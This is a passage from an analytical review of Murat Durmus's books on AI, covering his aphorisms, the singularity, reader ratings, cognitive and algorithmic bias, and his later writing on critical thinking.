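
The singularity is the idea that technology, particularly AI, may advance so fast that people can no longer control or understand it. EBSCO's *Technological singularity* traces the idea to the 1950s and cites Kurzweil's prediction that machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence by 2045. The usual mechanism is an AI that designs a better AI. If the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, so an unlimited number of redesigns would fit into two years. If the first takes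 T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the total is T/(1 − r) months, provided r is less than 1. If every redesign needs at least a month of testing, the total has no limit and this runaway doesn't happen, although progress could still be very fast.

In the opening aphorisms, the closest Durmus comes to a claim about minds and machines is "AI is an accelerator of evolution". The line makes more sense as a remark about technology and culture than about biology. It can't mean biological evolution in the ordinary sense, because AI doesn't shorten human generations. As a remark about technology and culture it is mild, since printing accelerated those too.

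Others now make much stronger claims. On July 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), experts replied that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. The second point is less clear-cut, because AI systems already help develop their successors by writing code and running experiments for the companies that build them. But people still direct this work, and faster progress alone doesn't show that they have lost control.

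### Demystifying AI and warning about it

On the first page of aphorisms, Durmus claims to have "demystified" AI, and on the second he compares it to a tsunami. The two claims are compatible, because understanding a danger doesn't remove it. Geologists can explain tsunamis quite well, but people on the coast still need to know when to evacuate.

An older post makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The line about AI being a transforming technology and not a revolutionary one goes back to a German article from November 2019, whose title says that AI must grow up in 2020. Durmus added there that AI's reputation as a cure-all far exceeded what it could do. Demystifying AI in this sense means correcting exaggerated sales claims, which can make its use safer, because a bank that believes its lending program is infallible will check it less and use it more widely.

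"Demystified" is still too strong a word, because Durmus himself has described "black box" systems. He also writes, in a passage quoted in the book's sales copy, that uncertainty spreads as AI becomes more advanced, whereas someone who had demystified AI would expect uncertainty to shrink.

When Durmus warns about AI as a tsunami, he leaves out the companies that build it. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a section of an AI textbook, uses the example of a tsunami to distinguish what is artificial from what is fake. A wave that engineers set off with explosives would be artificial, but it would drown people just as a natural one does. AI is more like that wave than a natural one, because particular people decide to build and release it. Durmus recognizes this elsewhere, when he complains about the power of a few large companies.

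## How was the book received, and how does it relate to his other books?

*Mindful AI* has drawn little public response. On November 17, 2025, three years after publication, it had an average rating of 4.0 on Goodreads from seven people. Four gave it five stars, one gave it four and two gave it two. Another 26 people had marked it as one they wanted to read. The booksellers ThriftBooks and Bookswagon showed no customer reviews. Web searches found no press reviews or scholarly citations. These results don't include any customer reviews on Amazon, through which Durmus published the book.

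### What the ratings can show

The only Goodreads review dates from October 29, 2022, four days after the Kindle edition came out. It consists of the word "Recommended" and the book's tagline, "Thoughts, Quotes, Essays, and Articles on Artificial Intelligence", with "Thought-Provoking" added in front of the tagline. It gives no opinion about anything in the book. The two readers who gave the book two stars didn't explain why.

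Seven ratings are too few for a reliable average. One more one-star rating would lower it from 4.0 to about 3.6. Even if the seven were a random sample of the book's readers, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.7 stars to the maximum of five, so typical readers might find the book anything from mediocre to excellent. The sample is also unlikely to be random, because people mostly choose books they expect to like, and the first buyers of a self-published book often include people who know the author.

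The same problem rules out using the ratings to compare Durmus's books. *The AI Thought Book*, the 2021 volume that he reworked into *Mindful AI*, averaged 4.17 stars from six ratings in January 2026. A single two-star rating would have pulled its average below that of *Mindful AI*.

A low number of ratings is also weak evidence about a book's influence, because many readers never rate anything. *The Cognitive Biases Compendium*, another of Durmus's books, has 95 readers on Leanpub alone. Aphorisms can spread without the book, too. Durmus decided to publish his because people liked them on social media, and someone who shares one there has no reason to rate the book it came from.

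Thinkers360 gives Durmus 223 points as a "thought leader", 110 of them as an author and 61 as an influencer. The site calculates the points with its own algorithm, and they don't show whether anybody changed their mind or built a system differently because of him. Better evidence of his influence would be a company that adopted one of his proposals, or a teacher who assigned the book.

### The same thoughts in three books

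Durmus has published his reflections on AI under at least three titles in two years.

| Book | Date | Pages | Tsunami comparison | Line about two data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Thought Book* | March 2021 | not listed | in the book | in the book |
| *Mindful AI* | October 2022 | 202 | in the book | in the book |
| *AI Is Much More Than Technology* | March 2023 | 246 | in the paperback's description | not in the description |

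For *Mindful AI*, Durmus revised some of the thoughts from *The AI Thought Book* and added the section of articles. In the earlier book, he called AI "highly Interdisciplinary" and concluded that people should approach it in a "Multidisciplinary & Holistic way". In *Mindful AI*, he kept the premise but replaced the advice with a worry that technology is far ahead of ethics. The later version is more interesting because people can disagree about whether ethics is behind and what would help it catch up, whereas hardly anyone would object to a holistic approach.

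Goodreads prints the later passage under the heading "AI is much more than Technology", which is also the title of Durmus's 2023 book. That book is probably a further edition of the material in *Mindful AI*, since it has the same subtitle, *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, and also consists of quotes, essays and articles. Its paperback is 44 pages longer, but the difference could be due to larger type or more illustrations rather than new text.

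Durmus may have made a third version to reach shops that don't buy from Amazon. He published *Mindful AI* through Amazon but sold the 2023 ebook through Draft2Digital, which distributes self-published books to many retailers. ThriftBooks has charged $21.90 for a new paperback of the 2023 book and $14.97 for one of *Mindful AI*, so anyone who owns one may want to compare the contents before buying the other.

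Essayists often reuse their own work, and Durmus says on the title page of *Mindful AI* that he has done so. The description of the 2023 paperback credits the tsunami line to "Murat Durmus" without mentioning that he had already published it twice. The line had not changed since 2021, although ChatGPT's release in the meantime had given people a much better idea of what they might need to be careful about with AI.

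People are more inclined to believe a statement they have encountered before, even though repetition adds no support for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it is the third entry in Durmus's catalog of biases.

### Biases, quotations and code

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in how people judge, decide or remember. *Cognitive Biases* (2022) covers 169 of them, and the *Compendium*, last updated in July 2023, covers "over 150" in 502 pages. Both have a bonus chapter on algorithmic bias, which Durmus says he added because the subject matters more as organizations use AI to make decisions.

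The chapter in *Cognitive Biases* distinguishes pre-existing, technical and emergent bias, a classification that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 1996. A bank's lending program could suffer from all three:

- **Pre-existing bias** comes from society. The program learns from the decisions of loan officers who distrusted certain districts.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the program. If it judges income by a single month, it will misjudge people who do seasonal work.
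- **Emergent bias** arises once people use the program. A landlord might choose tenants by a score that the bank designed for loans. The program can also create a feedback loop: if it rejects everyone from a district, the bank never finds out who there would have repaid, so nothing in its records corrects the mistake.

Only pre-existing bias requires someone to have been prejudiced. This limits what Durmus can achieve by urging people, in the motto of both books, to study their own biases and so reach "less biased conclusions". A loan officer who knows all 169 biases might make fairer decisions, which would improve the bank's records. But an engineer won't learn from studying those biases that one month is too short a period for measuring income.

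Knowing about a bias may not be enough to avoid it, either. One entry in *Cognitive Biases* is the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice biases in others more readily than in oneself. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, reminding engineers that algorithms can be biased did little to make their programs less biased. A catalog is more useful as a checklist for reviewing somebody else's work. Durmus sensibly addresses people who commission algorithms as well as those who develop them, since clients can insist on such a review. He thinks the subject is so important that he tells readers not to feel bad about downloading the ebook for free.

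Durmus has also compiled other people's sayings, including those of psychologists, physicists and the Persian poet Rumi. The Rumi collection is subtitled *Drops of Enlightenment*, much like the "thought drops" in the preface to *Mindful AI*. *Inside Alan Turing*, a 54-page volume on the British mathematician who helped found computer science, is the closest of these collections to AI. Durmus advertises it with Turing's remark that "We can only see a short distance ahead" but can see plenty that needs doing.

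That remark is the last sentence of Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. By then, Turing had proposed a test, answered nine objections and suggested how to build a machine that learns, so readers of the paper know what he thought needed doing. On its own, the sentence is general encouragement that would suit almost any project. A collection can lead people to the paper, but they still need to read the paper for that context.

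Durmus's definition of "mindful AI" in the booksellers' description is printed with an author's note that mentions *Inside Alan Turing*, a book he last updated in April 2023. If *Inside Alan Turing* first came out that year, the note was written after *Mindful AI* was published, and the definition may have been too.

Durmus's programming books are for a different audience. In his author's note, he mentions an introduction to 42 common machine learning algorithms and a guide to avoiding common pitfalls, and Leanpub lists a book on Python libraries. All three include code samples, which readers can check by running them, unlike aphorisms. Although Durmus states that AI is not a branch of computer science, he teaches it as one in these books.

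Two German titles, both undated, are closer in theme to *Mindful AI*. One translates as *Echoes from the Edge of the Abyss*. The other has a more practical focus, with 12 strategies for minimizing AI's negative effects on daily life.

### *Beyond the Algorithm*

In this undated ebook, which sells for $0.99, Durmus tries to "honor the human mind" in the age of AI. Its subtitle ends with "Wittgenstein Reloaded", and its form comes from the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein published in 1921. The *Tractatus* consists of statements numbered to show how they depend on each other, so statement 4.1 comments on statement 4, and 4.11 comments on 4.1.

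Durmus posted the fourth chapter on LinkedIn. It has 21 statements: an opening one, ten that develop it, and one comment on each of those ten. In the opening statement, Durmus envisions "a renaissance of human consciousness" in which the free spirit revives. People would depend less on AI for their thinking and would value slowness and conversation. Education would aim at wisdom instead of information.

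Durmus sometimes uses numbering as Wittgenstein does, to develop an earlier statement. After writing that education will turn to wisdom, he adds that wisdom "cannot be downloaded; it must be lived and experienced". Most of his one-line aphorisms come without a reason, but this addition explains why schools would still matter if every student had a machine that could answer any factual question.

In other places the book resembles the *Tractatus* only in appearance. The *Tractatus* ends, "Whereof one cannot speak, thereof one must be silent." Durmus adapts this in statement 4.10, writing that we cannot speak about "the journey of the human soul". In the next line he calls that journey "a path of self-discovery, growth, and fulfillment", which breaks Wittgenstein's rule about the limits of language. But Durmus describes his book as "a highly modest attempt" and somewhat experimental, so it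 would be unfair to hold it to the standard of the *Tractatus*.

*Beyond the Algorithm* has a very different mood from *Mindful AI*. The earlier book's sales copy contains a warning that uncertainty spreads as AI advances and that people must change their mindset "if we don't want to perish". *Beyond the Algorithm* describes uncertainty as beautiful, "a mystery to be embraced". Durmus may have two kinds of uncertainty in mind. People can enjoy not knowing how the universe began, but few enjoy not knowing whether they will have a job next year. He doesn't distinguish between the two, and most of the uncertainty that AI causes is unpleasant.

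The chapter's main statement about AI is that it will be "a partner on the human journey, not a leader". In his comment on this statement, Durmus adds that AI "serves to enhance human capabilities, not to replace them". These are different relationships, because business partners share decisions and can refuse a plan, while a tool or servant does what its owner wants. Durmus may be using "partner" only as a friendly word for a tool. If he means a true partner, people would have to give AI some authority, and they would need to know when it deserves that authority.

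It can also be hard to tell whether the person or the machine is leading. Suppose the bank's program recommends a decision on each loan and an officer signs it. The officer is formally in charge, but if she is busy and approves all 500 recommendations in a month without reading the files, the program makes the decisions. Psychologists call this excessive trust in a machine "automation bias", which is also in Durmus's catalog. The bank could test for it by including some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many she catches.

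Durmus does not explain how people would reach this future. In *Mindful AI*, he wanted to keep AI from fully entering people's lives until somebody had solved the control problem. An AI that is reliably a partner and never a leader would have to be under control in that sense, so in the hopeful chapter he assumes a solution to the problem he left open in the earlier book.

Readers who commented on the LinkedIn post liked it. One called it an "impressionistic take on AI" and a breath of fresh air, and another welcomed the change from "unquestioning AI fanboy stuff". They praised its spirit, writing and illustrations but didn't discuss any particular statement.

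### *Critical Thinking Is Your Superpower*

In *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower*, Durmus (2024) turned from how people build AI to how its users think. The book contains a short history and philosophy of critical thinking, a framework for practicing it, and exercises and tests. The Kindle edition (139 pages) came out on December 12, 2024, and the paperback (146 pages) came out the next day. By May 2026, the book had two ratings on Goodreads, one of four stars and one of two.

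Durmus argues that people live in "an age of instant answers, where convenience often replaces depth", and that this puts critical thinking at risk. He once joked in *The AI Thought Book* that the most promising use of AI was "Fighting Natural Stupidity with Artificial Intelligence". By 2024 he was more worried that AI would make people think less. Both effects are possible, even in the same person. A student may become a better thinker by asking a chatbot to find the weak point in her essay, but probably won't if she has it write the essay for her.

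The book also makes the warning in *Mindful AI* somewhat more specific. There, Durmus told readers to be mindful without explaining how; here he tells them to "ask better questions, doubt with purpose, and embrace complexity". Doubting with purpose is the most useful advice, because doubting everything is impractical. If a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than eight hours. If only 20 of the answers could cause real harm, she can check those in an hour and 40 minutes. If the errors are spread evenly, she will catch two and miss eight that matter little. This only works if she can tell in advance which mistakes would be harmful, a skill that exercises might improve.

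Durmus later called critical thinking "not a luxury but a duty". People can only have a duty to question what they can see. A chatbot user can check an answer against other sources, but someone rejected by a bank's program may never learn that a program was involved, let alone what data it used. Critical thinking by users therefore can't replace the rules, tests and company duties that Durmus called for in *Mindful AI*. A company might still prefer his later message, because telling customers to think for themselves is cheaper than fixing a product.

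The sales description of *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower* is in the first person ("I take you on a journey"), so Durmus evidently writes at least some of his own advertising. In it he claims that asking better questions, doubting and embracing complexity are "the only way to thrive" in a world of AI. That is too strong, because plenty of people will thrive thanks to money, useful connections or a job that AI can't do.

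Goodreads credited Durmus with 58 books in November 2025 and 66 in May 2026, though translations and separate editions can inflate such counts. Searches found no book or statement that he dated to 2025 or 2026, so his views on partnership and critical thinking may have changed since December 2024.
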